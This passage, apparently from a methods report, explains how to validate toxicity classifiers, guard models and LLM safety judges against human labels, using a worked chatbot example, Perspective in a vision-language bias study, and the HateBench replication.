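Score bands and prediction-powered inference use much of the same information, so using both adds little. After Liu and colleagues divided their data into ten score bands, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5 per cent in their main tests.

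The choice of method also depends on how old the labels are. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the human labels come from a period with a different harm rate. The sensitivity and specificity correction still works if the two error rates haven't changed. The company could therefore use prediction-powered inference when it has fresh labels, and the sensitivity and specificity correction for weekly monitoring in between.

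### Threshold, outside criterion and version

The company can also use the labelled sample to reset the threshold. If it lowered the threshold to include the second band, the classifier would catch 4,580 of the 5,300 harmful replies, or 86 per cent. But it would flag 20,000 replies, 77 per cent of them wrongly. That might be acceptable if staff review the flagged replies later, but not if the classifier blocks them automatically. The company should use one half of the labelled replies to choose the threshold and the other half to measure the classifier's error rates.

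So far, all the evidence comes from labellers following the company's own definition. An outside criterion adds evidence that neither the labellers nor the classifier produced. Divekar used 100 human labels to choose the best of three versions of a search system. A live A/B test, which shows different versions to different customers, then confirmed the ranking, with a gain of about 4 per cent in daily sales. For a questionnaire, the outside criterion would be behaviour in ordinary tasks, as in the study by Jung and colleagues.

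The homework company could check its classifier against complaints from schools. If flagged replies led to no more complaints than unflagged ones, the classifier would probably be measuring something that schools don't care about. Complaints are incomplete, though, since a pupil who agrees with a demeaning stereotype won't report it. The company can use them to help test whether higher scores go with more harm, but not to estimate how often harm occurs.

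The company then has to record what it has validated, including the classifier's version, the threshold, the labelling guide and the treatment of long replies. For an LLM judge, it should also record the prompt and settings. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers, and human labels where possible. A commercial service can sometimes be kept to one version too, as when Becker and colleagues used a dated snapshot of OpenAI's moderation model instead of the "latest" version.

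Finally, the company should list the events that would make the evidence out of date.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model, or new standing instructions for it | Sampling, labelling and error rates |
| A new language or group of users | The same, for that language or group |
| A new version of the classifier | Rescoring of the stored, labelled replies |
| Use of the classifier to filter training data or train the model | Human labels, with many from the low band |
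| An unexplained change in the share flagged | A small labelled sample from every score band |
| A year without any of these | The same small sample |

The yearly check is there to catch concept shift, which the share flagged may not reveal.

### Perspective on descriptions of photographs

Some borrowed instruments pass a check of this kind. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) used Perspective to score over 57 million responses from now-outdated models that describe images. The images came in sets, and within each set they differed only in the race, gender or physical traits of the person shown.

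Three of the researchers labelled 50 responses to a request for five keywords about the person's personality. They chose ten from each fifth of Perspective's scale. They agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa was still 0.88 when they set Perspective's threshold at 0.3 and counted it as a fourth annotator. On this sample, Perspective was about as consistent with the people as they were with one another.

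They then repeated the check on 50 responses that explicitly described a person as Black. Kappa was 0.86 among the people alone and 0.72 with Perspective included. Perspective flagged some harmless text that mentioned race together with a weapon, such as a description of a Black policewoman with a gun in her holster.

The kappa of 0.72 on the second sample overstates Perspective's agreement with people. It covers all six pairs among four annotators, Perspective and three people, and the three pairs made up of two people agreed closely. Without those pairs, the kappa between Perspective and the people is roughly 0.58. The same calculation for the first sample still gives 0.88.

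The lower figure matters because the study compared groups. Images of Black men and women made up 40 to 50 per cent of the most toxic cases in the comparisons of race and gender, although they were only two of the twelve groups. If Perspective wrongly flags more text about Black people, some of that difference comes from the instrument. The researchers were right to test this directly, and the second sample is more informative about their conclusion than the first.

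The researchers also chose the 0.3 threshold on the same 50 responses, so the first kappa is probably a little too high. The study's main measure was the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each set of images, which doesn't use a threshold. The check therefore supports sorting these responses into toxic and non-toxic better than it supports measuring small differences between scores.

### Guard models and LLM judges

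Perspective is closing, so many of its users will need a replacement. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

Guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, should be a better match for chatbot output. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on safe and unsafe prompts and completions, along with images and text in several languages, and that NVIDIA trained Nemotron Safety Guard on a partly synthetic multilingual set of prompts and responses. Unlike Perspective, both were therefore trained on the kind of text they will label. But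 they still have a target population, made up of certain models, languages and kinds of harm, and a new chatbot may fall outside it.

Some guard models also accept a written policy, so the user can define what counts as harmful. That solves part of the construct problem, but changing the policy can change the error rates, so the user has to validate the model and policy together.

General LLM judges also have weaknesses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) cites research in which apologetic or wordy phrasing affected judges' safety verdicts. Judges can also rely on surface cues, much as readability formulas do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the judges' ratings of how wordy a model was correlated at 0.87 with its word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. In *Do More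 Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 was right 68 per cent of the time when it predicted which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, though no judge could reach 100 per cent because people disagree about such preferences.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared guard models and other safety judges with 6,642 human labels on replies to adversarial prompts, and found that the judges performed only slightly better than chance on average. However, people labelled only replies that another judge had already called harmful. This left out most easy refusals, so the judges would probably do much better on ordinary traffic.

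The judge in the HateBench replication did better overall, but its agreement with human labels varied by model. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label most of their new samples, then labelled 900 by hand, 100 from each of nine models. The judge agreed with the human labels on 788 of them, or 87.6 per cent. It disagreed on 22 per cent of the samples from Dolly and 36 per cent of those from OPT. Most of the OPT errors were harmless texts that the judge labelled as hate.

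These errors affect any detector tested against the judge's labels. If the judge has labelled a harmless OPT text as hate, a detector that correctly leaves it unflagged is scored as wrong. On the original HateBench samples, which people had labelled, the judge's accuracy was 0.866. The original study reported the same accuracy for TweetHate, so the judge was no more accurate than the best detector being tested against its labels. The judge's F1 also varied between target groups, from 0.75 for text about Asian people to 0.96 for text about Christians.

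An AI judge's labels may also favour a detector from the same developer. On the original human-labelled samples, TweetHate had the highest F1 in the replication, just ahead of OpenAI's newer moderation model. On the new samples, labelled mostly by an OpenAI judge, the OpenAI detector came first on every measure. Becker and colleagues think the shared developer is the likely reason, but the texts had changed too, so the result doesn't prove this. A simple test would be to score the detectors on only the 900 samples with human labels.

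LLM judges can also agree closely with human labels. For *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, one person labelled 185 replies in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge and the annotator agreed on unsafe replies with a kappa of 0.86. The judge was also about equally reliable in each form, which mattered because the study compared the same requests across these forms. Labels from one annotator can't show how much people would disagree. The judge was clearly better than a simple phrase-matching detector, which missed most of the unsafe replies.

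### Adapting, replacing or retiring

If an instrument fails its check, its owner can adapt it, replace it or stop using it for that purpose. Adapting it usually takes the least work and keeps new results comparable with old ones, at least if only the threshold or the correction changes. This works best when the instrument still ranks texts well, as the spam filters did even though their thresholds were wrong for the new mail.

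A new threshold would only partly fix the homework company's classifier. It could catch the 1,400 harmful replies in the second band, but another 720 are scattered among 80,000 replies with low scores, and no practical threshold would catch those. Retraining on the labelled replies might help, but the company would then need new labelled replies to test the retrained classifier.

Before paying for that, the company could run a guard model on the same 2,000 labelled replies, using the same weights. Fiedler notes that comparing a new judge with the old one on an existing labelled set doesn't require new human labels. If the guard model did better, the company should run both for a few weeks so that it can tell a change in the chatbot from a change caused by switching instruments. A difference that depended on the nine harmful replies in the low band would be too uncertain to justify switching.

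It makes sense to retire an instrument when no evidence supports the intended use, or when a direct measurement is affordable. The company can stop using its classifier to decide on release, because 500 human labels are a better basis for that decision. It might still use the classifier for weekly monitoring, with error rates measured on the chatbot's own replies.
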